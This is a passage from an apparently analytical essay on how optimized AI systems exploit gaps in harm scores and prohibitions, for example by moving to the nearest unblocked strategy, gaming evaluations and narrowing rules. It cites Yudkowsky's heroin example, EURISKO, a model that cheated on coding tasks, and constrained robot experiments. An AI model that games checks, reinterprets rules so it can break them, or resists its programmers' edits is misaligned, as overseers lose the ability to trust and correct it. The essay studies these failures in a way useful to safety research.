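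Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (2002), in *Robust optimization*, give two examples from physical design. In the first, they chose settings for an antenna of 40 rings to minimize the signal it sends in unwanted directions, while keeping the main beam between 0.9 and 1. With the exact settings, the unwanted signal was at most 0.018. When they varied the settings at random by up to 0.1%, it was between 97 and 536, far stronger than the intended beam. In the second, they optimized a load-bearing arm built from thin bars to be as stiff as possible under one load. A different load 1% of that size could bend the arm 17 times as much, by their measure of flexibility. The arm was very stiff under the specified load but had almost no stiffness against others, much as a policy can do well on the harms that a score covers and badly on the rest.

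In most of these examples, protecting against the errors made the solution only slightly worse. For the NETLIB problems, solutions that could withstand errors of 0.1% were never more than 1% worse than the original optimum. A sturdier arm was about 0.2% less stiff under the main load. The antenna lost more performance. Its unwanted signal without errors rose from 0.018 to 0.065, but it stayed at or below 0.071 even with errors of 2%. In these problems, the engineers knew which numbers were uncertain and roughly by how much, which developers seldom know about a harm score.

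In reliability-based design, the engineer accounts for random errors by picking an acceptable probability of failure and looking for the best design that stays below it. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski use a similar rule, which adds a multiple of the error's standard deviation to the constrained quantity before comparing it with the limit. For normally distributed errors, a multiple of 5.24 keeps the probability of a violation below one in a million. They recommend the rule only when there is strong reason to think that the errors are random and that large ones are very rare. Errors that training has selected don't meet that condition, because the policy encounters them far more often than it would by chance.

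The rate of rare failures is also hard to estimate. *The Scaling Behaviors in Achieving High Reliability via Chance-Constrained Optimization* (2025) found that estimates from samples severely understate the probability of failure for highly reliable designs, mainly because the samples contain so few failures. A developer who wants fewer than one seriously harmful conversation in 100,000 would learn little from testing 1,000 conversations and finding no serious harm.

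### When errors do little damage

If every behavior's true harm is at most 0.02 above its measured harm, a policy with measured harm of 0.10 has a true harm of at most 0.12, however strongly it was optimized. This guarantee needs no assumption about randomness, but the 0.02 bound has to hold for every behavior that training could reach, which a test on ordinary conversations can't establish.

Errors that overstate harm reduce engagement but not safety. *Selected-Risk Calibration for Feasibility at Returned Decisions* (2026) makes this point about learned constraints in general. Where a learned constraint is stricter than the true one, it may reject good options, but anything it accepts is acceptable. It can accept an unacceptable option only where it is too lenient.

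Random errors matter less when the bad options are far from the limit. If the 20 variants had a true harm of 0.30 instead of 0.15, each would need an error of four standard deviations to pass, and the probability that any of them did would be about 0.06%. Errors also matter less when the variants share them. Smith and Winkler note that estimates often have a common component, which reduces the expected disappointment. If all 20 variants had the same error, they would pass or fail together, and the probability of a false acceptance would be 16% instead of 97%. But if the shared error were large enough for them to pass, comparing the variants would not reveal it.

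A developer can also distrust a good score. Smith and Winkler propose combining each estimate with what the analyst believed beforehand. If past variants had true harms averaging 0.15, with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the measurement error has the same standard deviation, then the best guess for a variant that scores 0.07 is 0.11, which is over the limit. Ben-Haim objects that somebody has to supply the prior probabilities. Requiring scores to be below the limit by some margin is a cruder way to allow for the same error.

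Testing again with new conversations catches most variants that passed by chance. If each of the 20 variants has to pass two tests with independent errors, the probability that at least one gets through falls from 97% to 40%. But retesting doesn't catch the wistful style, which would score 0.06 on every test.

Noise in the harm signal can make a system more cautious. In *Cross-entropy optimization with prioritized constraints* (2026), a planner had to steer to a goal without hitting an obstacle or leaving its workspace. Errors in the measured distances to these boundaries made it overcautious. One possible reason is that a path has to look safe at every step, so noise that varies from step to step rules out more paths than it lets through. The dangerous error was in the planner's estimate of speed. When it had exact distances but misjudged speed by 80%, it reached the goal but broke the limits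 in three of five runs.

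## The nearest unblocked strategy argument

A developer can forbid a particular harmful behavior rather than score harm. If the chat assistant makes people feel guilty for saying goodbye, the developer can add a rule against guilt-tripping. In the Arbital article *Nearest unblocked strategy*, Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that such rules often lead a system to do something very similar to what they forbid.

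His example is an AI whose goal is to make people happy. At first it organizes files, tells jokes and helps landladies take out the garbage. As it becomes more capable, it considers more options and starts planning to give people heroin. The programmers notice in time and subtract 100 points from the value of any event in which the AI administers heroin. More rounds like this follow.

| What the programmers penalize | What the AI plans next |
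|---|---|
| The AI giving people heroin | Giving them cocaine |
| The AI giving people any drug on the official list | Inventing a happiness drug that isn't on the list |
| The AI forcing any psychoactive drug on people | Building a separate machine to administer heroin |
| Any machine forcing heroin on people | Paying humans to administer it |
| Anybody giving people such drugs against their will | Running ads that persuade people to take heroin |
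| AIs persuading people to use drugs | Taking out the garbage again |

The last patch seems to work. But the AI keeps improving until the programmers can no longer edit it against its will, and then it finds that it could alter people's brains so that they produce extreme amounts of their own opiates.

Every patch in the story stops the plan it was written for. The next bad plan appears only when the AI gains more options, so a period without bad plans after a patch is weak evidence that the patch was enough. Yudkowsky grants that the story could end well if the AI kept checking new plans with its users, hid nothing and always let the programmers edit its goal, but he wouldn't want to rely on that.

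The second-best plan often resembles the best one, though this isn't guaranteed. Whatever makes the best plan work usually makes similar plans work too. Training also changes a model in small steps, so it tends to first reach behavior close to what the model already does.

### The three premises and a goodbye

Yudkowsky lists three conditions under which he expects the problem. Suppose training rewards the chat assistant for longer conversations, and its developer has just forbidden it from guilt-tripping users who say goodbye.

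The argument applies only if something is searching for whatever achieves the goal. Training can do this searching, so the assistant doesn't have to plan anything. If guilt trips kept users talking by making it awkward to leave, training will also reinforce other replies that make leaving awkward. The premise is much weaker for a model that picked up guilt-tripping by imitating human conversations and isn't trained for engagement. It may still have other bad habits, but forbidding one creates no new pressure to develop the rest.

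The domain also has to be so rich that nobody can list every act close to the forbidden one. Yudkowsky contrasts this with tic-tac-toe, where programmers who forbid a program to play in the center can check every other square and confirm that none works almost like the center. Replies to a goodbye are too varied to check this way. The assistant could remark that it will be quiet later, remember something important at the last moment, ask one more question, or take offense so mildly that two reviewers would disagree about whether it had. The premise would fail if the app let the assistant choose from only five farewells.

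Finally, the developer must be unable to specify exactly what is valuable. Chess is a rich domain, but a chess program can recognize a win exactly, so nobody has to keep patching its definition of good play. Yudkowsky allows for an exception. If an early, weak program kept throwing its queen onto the right edge of the board for strange reasons, forbidding that might well lead it to use the left edge instead.

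For goodbyes, the developer wants something like "people leave when they want to and feel fine about it." That is hard to turn into a formula. Some departing users are glad to be reminded of the question they came with, and "I'll miss you" can be kind or manipulative depending on who hears it. Yudkowsky compares this to the word "poisonous," which is a single word to a human but refers to a very complicated set of molecules. If a developer could convey everything that "low-value" covers, one instruction to avoid low-value behavior could replace the list of bans.

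A developer can sometimes keep this premise from applying by giving up some value. For example, the app could end the conversation whenever a user says goodbye. This rule is easy to specify exactly and leaves the assistant no chance to reply, but it also cuts off users who would have liked the reminder.

### Edge instantiation

Arbital's *Edge instantiation* describes a related problem that arises before anyone forbids anything. The highest-scoring solution tends to be a weird extreme that hardly resembles what people had in mind. Bill Hibbard, an early writer on the subject, suggested giving AIs the goal of making humans smile. Yudkowsky replied that the AI would fill the universe with tiny molecular smiley faces. Making each smile as small as possible maximizes their number, and the goal doesn't specify a size. Stuart Russell, an AI researcher, has observed more generally that maximizing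 some features of a solution tends to push unconstrained features to extreme values.

Suppose engagement for the chat assistant means the number of messages exchanged. The best policy might then be to break every answer into dozens of one-word messages. No rule forbids this, so the assistant isn't working around a constraint. If the developer now requires at least ten words per message, the assistant will move to the nearest unblocked strategy, which is to send messages of exactly ten words.

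The two problems often occur together, but they are different. Edge instantiation is about where the maximum lies, and the nearest unblocked strategy is about where it moves after a prohibition. The new behavior can be ordinary, like a slightly sad remark at a goodbye. An extreme solution also doesn't have to be near a harm limit. The one-word messages are extreme in length, which nobody was measuring.

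In the article's second example, somebody tells an artificial agent to fill a cauldron, expecting it to add four buckets of water, but it floods the workplace because more water earns a higher score. The owner then forbids it to move more than 50 kilograms of material. The agent moves less than that to build other agents, which flood the workplace.

Asking for less doesn't necessarily help. Suppose the goal counts as fully achieved at four buckets, with no credit for more. The agent can still raise the probability of success from 99.9% to 99.99% by building copies of itself that keep refilling the cauldron. Suppose instead that it accepts any plan with at least a 99.9% chance of success. Flooding the room still qualifies, so the agent may choose that plan for an unrelated reason, such as that it uses less disk space.

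### Forbidding a behavior and limiting a quantity

Unlike a ban, which affects only the behaviors it covers, a limit on harm affects every behavior with a harm score. Here is how the assistant's possible replies to a goodbye might compare, using invented numbers.

| Reply | Extra minutes of conversation | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| Plain goodbye | 0 | 0 |
| Topic for tomorrow | 1 | 0.01 |
| Cliffhanger | 5 | 0.25 |
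| Sad remark | 5.5 | 0.28 |
| Guilt trip | 6 | 0.30 |

Without any rule, the assistant always guilt-trips. If the developer forbids that, it switches to sad remarks, and if the developer forbids those too, it switches to cliffhangers. The two bans together reduce the harm by only a sixth. A penalty on guilt trips works no better than a ban. Any penalty worth more than half a minute of conversation makes the assistant switch to sad remarks, and raising it to 100 minutes has no further effect.

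If the developer instead limits average harm to 0.10 and the scores are accurate, the best policy suggests a topic for tomorrow in about 69% of goodbyes, guilt-trips in the other 31%, and never uses the neighboring behaviors. The average limit restricts how often the assistant guilt-trips, whereas a ban makes it switch to a similar behavior. If the developer applies the 0.10 limit to every reply, the assistant always suggests a topic for tomorrow. This rule also excludes harmful replies that nobody thought of, as long as their harm scores are accurate.

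A limit fails in the same way as a ban if the harm measure has a gap. A ban on guilt-tripping is equivalent to a limit of zero on a harm measure that scores guilt trips 1 and everything else 0. Under that measure, the sad remark is a false acceptance, and training selects it for the same reason that it selects any behavior whose harm is underrated.

The boundary theorem adds little for a flat ban, because under a limit of zero every permitted policy has a measured harm of exactly zero and is already at the limit. When a limit above zero binds, the theorem makes the informal argument more exact by showing that an optimal policy uses the whole allowance. It also requires fewer assumptions, since Fan and colleagues prove it for any finite number of situations and actions. It therefore holds even in a domain as small as tic-tac-toe, where a programmer could list every neighbor of a forbidden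 move. But it doesn't identify the behavior that uses up the allowance, which Yudkowsky's argument is meant to predict.

### EURISKO's fleets

In the early 1980s, a computer program called EURISKO exploited one set of rules after another. Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford, had built it to discover new concepts and rules of thumb, and he set it to work on a science-fiction wargame called Traveller. Players had a trillion imaginary credits to spend on a fleet, under more than 100 pages of rules. EURISKO's fleet won the national tournament in 1981, and Lenat reports in his paper *EURISKO* that nobody connected with the program had played the game before the tournament.

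The program started from a conventional design of 20 large ships and improved it through simulated battles. It ended up with a fleet of 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armored, with many small weapons. The fleet also included a tiny ship so agile that no reasonable enemy could hit it. If the fleet was losing, it could withdraw and repair every other ship, then effectively start the battle again.

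Much of EURISKO's success came from details of the rules. For example, a hit on a ship's crew reduced the crew to the next lower power of ten, so a crew of 370 became 100. EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100 and the ship could fight as before.

Another tactic exploited a rule requiring each fleet to hold back a minimum share of its tonnage as fuel tenders, which carry fuel for the other ships. Lenat writes that one of the program's rules of thumb suggested using warships as the tenders. A moderately damaged ship at the front could then trade places with a fresh warship from the rear. The rules allowed such swaps, but players had made them only in desperation, late in nearly deadlocked battles.

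For 1982, the organizers made the swaps slower and prohibited repairs, which made the unhittable ship nearly useless. According to Lenat, the rule changes created more loopholes than they closed. One new loophole was to have a damaged ship sink itself so that it wouldn't slow the fleet down.

EURISKO won again in 1982. Lenat told a journalist that the organizers had announced the final rules only about a week before the tournament (Johnson, 1984, *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own*). Lenat thought a week would have been too short in 1981, but the program could now reuse general lessons from that year. One lesson was that the best design was usually nearly, but not quite, extreme. The organizers then said they would end the tournaments if he entered and won in 1983, so he stopped competing.

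This is good evidence that closing one loophole can open others, but it is weaker evidence that the next strategy will be the nearest one. Most ships in the 1981 fleet were slow and heavily armored, and most of those in the 1982 fleet were fast and had no armor. The method of looking for near-extreme designs carried over, and that is closer to edge instantiation. Lenat also helped EURISKO by going through its results about every 12 hours of running time, deleting bad rules and rewarding good ones, and he gave himself about 60% of the credit for the win.

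### Would anybody build such a system?

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, responded in the comments on Yudkowsky's article. He agreed that a system told to maximize something except in a few forbidden ways looks "totally doomed," so he thought it unlikely that anybody would build one. He expected reasonable people to work on designs that either succeed or fail for subtle reasons, instead of patching an obviously hopeless one. He therefore read the argument more as a case against building an AI that pursues an explicitly defined goal than as a problem that AI developers in general will have to solve.

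Yudkowsky had trouble finding a point on which he and Christiano clearly disagreed. His best guess was that they differed on whether advanced AI systems will maximize anything over a rich set of options. Yudkowsky thought such systems would. He expected Christiano to say no and to point to approval agents, Christiano's design for systems that take the actions a human overseer would rate highly. Yudkowsky answered that such a system would probably turn out to maximize something once somebody worked out the details. He also offered to clarify in the article that the problem depends on this kind of maximization.

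Developers have since built systems much like those Christiano thought unlikely. Safe RLHF maximizes helpfulness under a limit on harm, and Meta optimized its social chatbots for engagement while classifiers rejected unsafe messages. These systems count only partly against his forecast, because they learn their measures of helpfulness, engagement and harm from human judgments and behavior, while he was objecting to goals and penalties written down explicitly. However, training a model to earn high ratings also searches for whatever people rate highly, which is roughly what Yudkowsky predicted for approval agents.

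### Learning the rule behind the patches

A system might also work out what its prohibitions have in common. In 2017 the researcher Stuart Armstrong gave the example of a cleaning robot that rushes through its work and knocks over a white vase. Its owner forbids it to break white vases, so it breaks a blue one, and the owner forbids that too. Armstrong proposed that the robot should treat the growing list as examples and infer that it shouldn't break vases at all. He pointed out that even the first prohibition requires some learning, because the robot has to recognize white vases in any place or light. He hoped that a system could eventually infer quite different restrictions from such a list, such as not to imprison small children. He left open whether a system could do this without learning to manipulate the people who write the prohibitions.

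Teaching a rule through examples works best when the intended rule is also the simplest one that fits them. "Don't break vases" is simpler than a list of the colors of vases not to break. But if a person rewards a robot by pressing a button, the simplest explanation of the reward is that it comes from the button, and a robot that learns this may try to get the button pressed. Bans on guilt trips, sad remarks and cliffhangers could teach the assistant to let people leave or to avoid whatever reviewers flag, and these lessons differ only in cases that no reviewer has seen.

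A system may understand what its programmers meant without that understanding affecting what it tries to do. The *Edge instantiation* article supports this point with the orthogonality thesis, the claim that a system can be highly intelligent and have almost any goal. The point answers a common objection that capable systems don't need so many examples because they already understand what a prohibition is for. For example, a current language model can explain why guilt-tripping is bad and easily recognize a sad remark as another instance of it.

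Experiments from 2026 suggest that language models do extend prohibitions to new cases, at least when no reward pushes the other way. *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (2026) describes training models to reason about written principles. After this training, serious violations of principles that were new to the models became less frequent, including in medicine and finance, which the training hadn't covered. *Self-CTRL* (2026) describes training that makes a model's stated principles match its behavior better, and the improvement carried over to principles and kinds of request left out of training. But that result is about consistency, and a model with bad or very vague principles can also be consistent.

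Smaller experiments show models following the letter of a list more reliably than its purpose. In *Don't Say It!* (2026), language models play Taboo, a game in which the player describes a word without using certain forbidden words. When one model reasoned before answering, it never used an exact forbidden word, but it sometimes used a related form, the way "swimmer" is related to "swim".

Ikeda and Ishikawa (2026), in *Where the Evidence Lives*, report something similar about Lita, a companion chatbot that they tested on nine colleagues for about a month. A one-line instruction not to sound like a poem didn't work, so they added a list of forbidden expressions, which they later refined. The listed expressions appeared in about 1% of Lita's messages, compared with 17.4% of the notes it wrote about itself, where the ban didn't apply. But Lita used unlisted words about sounds and other sensations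 at about twice the participants' rate, after adjusting for length. One participant complained of its fixation on sound.

The ban may still have had some effect on words outside the list, since Lita used unlisted sensory words only about half as often in its messages as in its notes. The comparison is rough because notes about oneself are a different kind of writing. Lita's model also received no training against the ban, so the experiment shows how far the model extended an instruction but doesn't show what happens when optimization pushes a model to get around one.

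Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, come closer to testing that. They trained a model to follow a short constitution with rules against causing harm and gaming evaluations, then trained it further with rewards for breaking one of these rules. The constitution slowed the learning of harmful answers but didn't prevent it, and the model also learned to cheat on coding tasks. It reasoned that its rules didn't cover the request before 92% of its harmful answers, compared with 34% for the original model, which had the same later training but had never learned the constitution. The model kept the prohibited act and narrowed its reading of the prohibition, whereas the AI in Yudkowsky's story finds a new act outside the prohibition.

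Giving reasons for the rules made little difference in these experiments. But the only version of the constitution that gave a substantive reason justified every rule by American interests, which few people would consider the point of a rule against harm. Khursheed and colleagues also cite other work from 2026 in which explaining the values behind rules made models less likely to reinterpret the rules to excuse breaking them. In their own experiments, some of the effect of training carried over to other tasks. After learning to cheat on coding tasks, the models with a constitution still cheated less than the original model on short written tasks.

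Understanding a prohibition therefore seems to help most when breaking it earns nothing. But an assistant trained for longer conversations earns reward for every harmful reply that keeps a user talking. None of these experiments trained a model for engagement while adding one ban after another, which would be the most direct test of Yudkowsky's argument. Filtering harmful conversations out of the training data raises much the same question, because the model may learn the filter's purpose or only its boundaries.

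### Permitted lists

Yudkowsky recommends listing what an AI may do instead of what it may not. A permitted list excludes any action its writers failed to think of, which a forbidden list would allow. An assistant with five approved farewells can't guilt-trip anybody unless one of the five is a guilt trip. But it also can't say anything useful that isn't on the list, for instance when somebody in distress breaks off a conversation.

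Lita could start a conversation for only three permitted reasons: a clearly new topic, a specific reference to a past episode, or a first approach after at least ten minutes of silence. A separate check enforced this list, along with five conditions under which Lita had to stay silent, and was supposed to block a message when in doubt. Of 56,289 candidate messages, 441 got through. The permitted list doesn't explain all of the blocking, because the most common obstacle was a ban on repeating recent themes, which applied to 62.6% of everything checked. Two participants still complained that Lita kept returning to the same topic.

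The check was therefore very strict and still let through some of what it was meant to stop. The list itself also had a gap, because its third reason was only about timing, so a guilt trip sent after ten minutes of silence would have qualified. A permitted list protects users only if its entries are narrow enough to exclude everything unacceptable, and in open-ended conversation, entries that narrow would leave the assistant with little to say.

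## Evidence from simulated robots

Researchers mostly test constrained reinforcement learning on simulated robots, because a simulator records every violation and can run a policy thousands of times without hurting anybody. The results show where trained policies end up relative to the limit, and what happens when a robot's estimates of harm or of its surroundings are wrong.

### A robot among hazards

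In SafetyPointGoal1, a standard task from the Safety-Gymnasium collection, a small robot on a flat field earns reward by driving to a goal and incurs cost by entering hazards. Driving around a hazard usually takes longer than driving through it, so reward and cost conflict. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (Gao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) uses a cost limit of 25 for an episode of up to 1,000 steps, and also tests limits of 15 and 0. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (Li, Kooij and Spaan, 2026) uses a limit of 10 for a set of harder navigation tasks.

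Fan and colleagues compared their algorithm, which steers cost toward the limit from either side, with two existing ones, CRPO and ESPO, on SafetyPointGoal1. CRPO optimizes reward while the policy is within the limit and reduces cost when it isn't. ESPO adjusts each update according to how much the reward and cost gradients conflict. The new algorithm kept cost near the limit and earned the most reward, while CRPO and ESPO kept it well below the limit.

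This fits the theory in one respect, since the policies with slack earned less. But the three algorithms differ in other ways too, so slack may not explain the whole gap in reward. The new algorithm also stayed near the limit because Fan and colleagues designed it to. The other two algorithms, which weren't designed to do this, stopped short of the limit. Both treat it as a condition that a policy either meets or doesn't, so a policy with a lot of slack satisfies it as well as one with none.

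The result also comes from only one task, and Fan and colleagues don't claim that the ranking would hold in others. They present the results as curves and don't state the limit or the final costs in the text, so it is hard to tell what share of the allowance "well inside" means. They also knew of no earlier paper that reported a policy's distance from the limit, so there is little to compare the result with.

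### Where other robots ended up

Some papers reported final costs for other reasons. Liu and colleagues, who proved the coin-flip version of the boundary theorem in 2022, trained three kinds of robot on two tasks with a cost limit of 5. In the Run task, a robot earns reward for moving fast between two boundaries, and each step outside the boundaries or above a speed limit adds 1 to its cost. In the Circle task, a robot earns reward for going around a circle that extends beyond the safe area.

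Two of the six trained policies ended up close to the limit. In the Circle task, the drone and the four-legged "ant" reached about 90% of the limit, with average costs of 4.55 and 4.47, while the car reached 26%. In the Run task, the ant reached 26%, the car 3% and the drone 0%.

The car could have gained little reward by using the rest of its allowance. In a later experiment, Liu and colleagues interfered with its sensors and made it break the rules at almost every step. Its reward rose only from 561 to 625, while its cost rose from 0.16 to 184. Driving like that in 2.6% of runs would have used up the whole allowance and raised average reward by about 0.3%. According to the theorem, the best policy takes even a gain that small, but training may easily miss it.

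Other robots exceeded the limit. Gao and colleagues report that a standard multiplier method exceeded the limit of 25 in a task where a simulated cheetah has to run without going too fast. That method earned more reward in the task than their own, which stayed within the limit. Wu and colleagues compared five methods that learn only from the current policy's experience, and none met the limit in every task.

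So trained robots end up on both sides of the limit, at varying distances from it. The theorem describes the best policy, but a trained policy also depends on how conservative the algorithm is, how accurate its estimates are and when training stopped.

### Swinging around the limit

Training often carries a policy back and forth across the limit. *SGPC* (Liu, Zhang and Cong, 2026) suggests two causes. First, the multiplier falls once the policy is inside the limit, so reward dominates again and can push the policy back out. Second, the networks that predict reward and cost may have trained mostly on behavior outside the limit or close to it, so their predictions can be unreliable just after the policy gets inside.

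Their remedy gives the policy a safer action to imitate. When an action's predicted cost is too high, the method tries small random changes to it and picks one that lowers the predicted excess without changing the action much. Training then pulls the policy toward the safer action. The strength of this pull doesn't fall once the policy is inside the limit, so it can act again as soon as the policy drifts out. They report fewer violations and much smaller swings in cost, with about the same reward or more.

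Wu and colleagues instead make the penalty react faster. An ordinary multiplier changes a little with each update, so it can stay high long after the policy has become safe. They replace it in the policy's update with

> multiplier in use = λ + *a* × (estimated cost − *d*), or zero if the result is negative

where *a* is a constant that the researcher chooses. Suppose λ is 3 and *a* is 10. If the estimated cost is 0.2 over the limit, the multiplier in use is immediately 5, and if it is 0.2 under the limit, the multiplier in use is 1. With *a* set to zero, cost and reward swung so much that both suffered. When *a* was too large, reward grew very slowly. They used 10 in most tasks and up to 1,000 in a few with more complicated robots.

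The policy can still approach the limit when the swings are damped. In the two tasks that Wu and colleagues examined most closely, cost became steadier and moved closer to the limit as training went on. This is better evidence of a pull toward the limit than Fan and colleagues' result, because Wu and colleagues' method has no term that raises cost. When cost is below the limit, the method only relaxes the penalty.

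### Cost estimates that come out too low

The simulator reports the cost of each step, but the limit applies to the total. The methods therefore train a neural network to predict the cost still to come and change the policy to lower that prediction when cost is too high. Lowering the prediction favors actions whose cost the network underestimates, because the lowest of several noisy estimates is usually too low.

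Two features of training can make the error larger. The network learns partly from its own predictions, since its target for each step is that step's cost plus the predicted cost from the next step on. A prediction that is too low therefore lowers the predictions for the steps leading up to it. Many methods also reuse experience from earlier versions of the policy so that they need less new data. That experience may include few of the situations the current version encounters, which makes the predictions for those situations worse.

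Wu and colleagues measured the error in a widely used method of this second kind. At intervals during training, they ran the current policy for 100 episodes and compared the average actual cost with the network's prediction. The network severely underestimated cost, and the policy often exceeded the limit.

Gao and colleagues made the same comparison with 1,000 episodes at a time, for two methods that use only fresh experience. Both methods consistently underestimated cost in several environments, so reusing old data can't be the whole explanation. They argue that underestimates do more damage than overestimates because a policy avoids actions that look too costly, which keeps those errors from spreading, but seeks out rewarding actions that look safer than they are.

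Wu and colleagues trained the rival methods more on the same data, by increasing the number of updates for each simulated step to as many as 20. These methods earned more reward but didn't keep to the limit any better.

### Raising the estimate

The remedy that Wu and colleagues propose is to use an upper confidence bound, an estimate chosen to be probably at or above the true cost. They train four to six cost networks on the same data, starting each from different random values, and combine their predictions:

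> cautious estimate = average prediction + *k* × standard deviation of the predictions

Suppose six networks predict costs of 8, 9, 10, 10, 11 and 12. The average is 10 and the standard deviation is about 1.3, so with *k* at 0.5 the cautious estimate is about 10.6. If the limit is 10.5, the multiplier rises, whereas it would have fallen with the plain average.

They set *k* to 0.5 in all but one task. Setting it to zero caused many more violations, and in two tasks where a robot has to press the right button among several, the policy never settled within the limit. A larger *k* generally lowered cost, but too large a value also reduced reward. The correction shrinks as the networks train on more data and their estimates begin to agree, so the policy can operate closer to the limit later in training.

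Disagreement among the networks reveals only some errors, because they all learn from the same data and can agree on a wrong prediction. In one of the button tasks, the cautious estimate still didn't err on the high side early in training. Wu and colleagues attribute this to how rarely the robot incurred any cost. Rare harms would cause the same problem in other settings.

Li and colleagues address the same problem by having each network predict a range of possible total costs instead of a single number. The method pools the values from all the networks and drops the lowest few. If the pooled values were 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, dropping the lowest two would raise the average from 5 to 7. For reward, the method drops the highest values instead, because the usual error there is overestimation.

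Li and colleagues also restrict how far the robot may stray from its current policy to try something new. If a full exploratory step would push predicted cost over the limit, the robot takes a shorter one. They warn that this works only when the cost predictions are reliable, which they often aren't early in training.

Gao and colleagues' method stores situations in which the robot recently incurred cost. When the robot enters a similar situation, the method adds to that situation's cost, and the addition is larger the more closely the situation resembles the ten nearest stored ones. The method also compares its estimates with the costs that followed, then raises the addition if the estimates were too low and lowers it if they were too high. In their tests, this brought the estimation error close to zero and greatly reduced violations, with reward comparable to other methods.

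They also tried the much simpler approach of adding a constant to the cost estimate everywhere. This lowered the robot's performance, and a constant of 5 led to more violations than a constant of 3. Their method therefore seems to help by raising the estimate in the right places. But the memory can only cover dangers that the robot has already met and that the simulator has assigned a cost to.

### Small errors in what the robot observes

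A policy can also break the limit because its sensor readings are wrong. In their 2022 experiments, Liu and colleagues tested this on the six policies described above. They left the cost, the robot and the policy unchanged, but altered the numbers the policy received from its sensors at each step, each by at most 0.05 for the car and 0.025 for the other robots.

They chose some changes at random. They found others by searching, at every step, for the permitted change that would lead the policy to the action with the highest predicted cost. A third kind came from the same search, but for the highest predicted reward. The table gives the average cost per episode, with a limit of 5 throughout.

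| Task | No changes | Random changes | Chosen to raise cost | Chosen to raise reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car-Run | 0.16 | 16.7 | 184 | 184 |
| Drone-Run | 0 | 20.5 | 79 | 79 |
| Ant-Run | 1.3 | 2.2 | 66 | 121 |
| Car-Circle | 1.3 | 29.6 | 39 | 89 |
| Drone-Circle | 4.6 | 14.3 | 24 | 20 |
| Ant-Circle | 4.5 | 4.9 | 67 | 81 |

An episode of Car-Run has 200 steps, so a cost of 184 is close to one violation per step. Random changes of the same size raised the cost far less, though still to three times the car's limit. The gap between random and chosen changes was much smaller for the car and the drone in the Circle task. Random changes hardly affected the ant.

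The changes chosen to raise reward did at least as much damage as those chosen to raise cost in five of the six tasks. This would be expected if the robots were already near the highest reward that the limit allows, because any policy that earns more than that must break the limit. In four tasks, including Car-Run, the robot's reward rose during these attacks, so an operator who monitored only reward would have seen an improvement. Liu and colleagues also tested changes chosen to lower reward, in four tasks, and average cost stayed below 1.2 in all of them.

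The car in the Run task had used only 3% of its allowance before the changes, so a lack of slack doesn't seem to explain its result. But it was probably driving just below the speed limit. Reward in this task mostly measures distance covered, and the car earned 90% as much when it kept to the rules as when it broke one at nearly every step. The average cost doesn't show how close the car was to the cutoff, because a speed just below the limit has a cost of 0 and one just above it has a cost of 1.

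Liu and colleagues also derive a bound on the harm from misreading a single step:

> increase in expected cost ≤ 2 × *L* × ε × (*p* × *C* + γ × *C* / (1 − γ))

Here ε is the largest change to the observation, and *L* measures how abruptly the policy's choice of action changes when the observation does. *C* is the highest cost of one step, *p* is the highest probability of entering an unsafe situation on the next step, and γ sets how much later costs count. They take *p* as a reason for the policy to keep a safe distance from unsafe situations. In their experiments, however, γ was 0.995, which makes the second term in the brackets 199 × *C*, while the first is at most *C*. Almost all of the bound therefore comes from costs later in the episode, and reacting smoothly to observations would lower it much more than keeping a safe distance.

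The figure of 184 comes from one training method. With the same changes to the observations in Car-Run, two other methods reached average costs of 27 and 23, and a third ranged from 42 to 168 depending on how much randomness its training encouraged. All of these exceed the limit, but how far they exceed it depends on the method.

### Training against the worst case

Liu and colleagues then applied the chosen changes during training, a technique called adversarial training. The policy has to earn reward and keep to the limit while receiving altered observations, and the permitted changes grow as training goes on. In Car-Run, this reduced the cost under attack from 184 to nearly zero, but it also reduced ordinary reward by 10%, from 561 to 506.

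Reward fell more in other tasks, by 40% in Car-Circle (from 447 to 270) and by 56% in Drone-Circle. Training with random changes reduced reward less, but it did not lower the worst-case cost in Car-Run, which stayed at 184 under attack.

In principle, a policy that meets the limit under the most harmful permitted changes meets it under all of them, but training against those changes requires a search that finds them. The adversarially trained car in the Circle task had an average cost of 1.4 under changes chosen to raise cost, but 9.0, above the limit of 5, under changes chosen to raise reward. The search for high cost had evidently missed some of the most harmful changes. Training against the reward-raising changes instead brought both costs below 2.3 in this task, though not in every other task.

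### From hazards to users

These experiments show that optimization can turn fairly small errors into large violations, at least for some methods. They are less informative about harm to users, mainly because a simulated robot's harm measure is correct by definition. The simulator defines how much harm entering a hazard causes, and nothing else the robot does counts as harm. The robots' errors were in predicting harm and reading sensors. With a chatbot, the harm score given to a reply can also be wrong.

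This difference affects whether experience corrects the error. When a robot drives into a hazard it underestimated, it receives the true cost and can predict better next time. An assistant that uses the wistful style from the earlier example receives the same low harm score every time, so more training adds evidence that the style is safe. Gao and colleagues prove that their estimates approach the true cost with enough experience, but they note that costs in their simulator have no noise and may be less accurate in reality. When costs are inaccurate, they suggest judging a situation by the total cost expected to follow it, which would average out occasional errors but wouldn't help with a harm that the score always misses.

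The tasks also aren't evidence of how often a harm limit would bind in practice, because researchers choose tasks in which it does. In Wu and colleagues' running tasks, the limit is half the speed a robot reaches without one. Liu and colleagues considered only problems in which a policy can get more reward by breaking the limit. If a model's safest replies were also its most engaging, training it to be engaging wouldn't push it toward the limit.

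Wu and colleagues ran one test outside simulation, on an advertising platform. Over four weeks, they compared bidding policies on about 205 million records from 47,244 advertisers. Each policy was meant to maximize what the advertisers paid while giving each of them a promised return on their spending. In the fourth week, their method brought in more than twice as much as the next best and fell short of the promised return less often than any other, but its violation rate was still 17%. The harm here is a shortfall in money, which a platform can measure far more directly than distress or dependence.

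Simulators would be a good way to test a flawed harm measure, because researchers could train a robot on a cost that omits one kind of hazard and also record the true cost. Fan, Wu, Gao, Liu and their colleagues instead judged their robots by the same simulator cost they used in training. Language models provide more direct evidence about harm scores that can disagree with an independent judgment of harm.

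## Language models choosing among filtered answers

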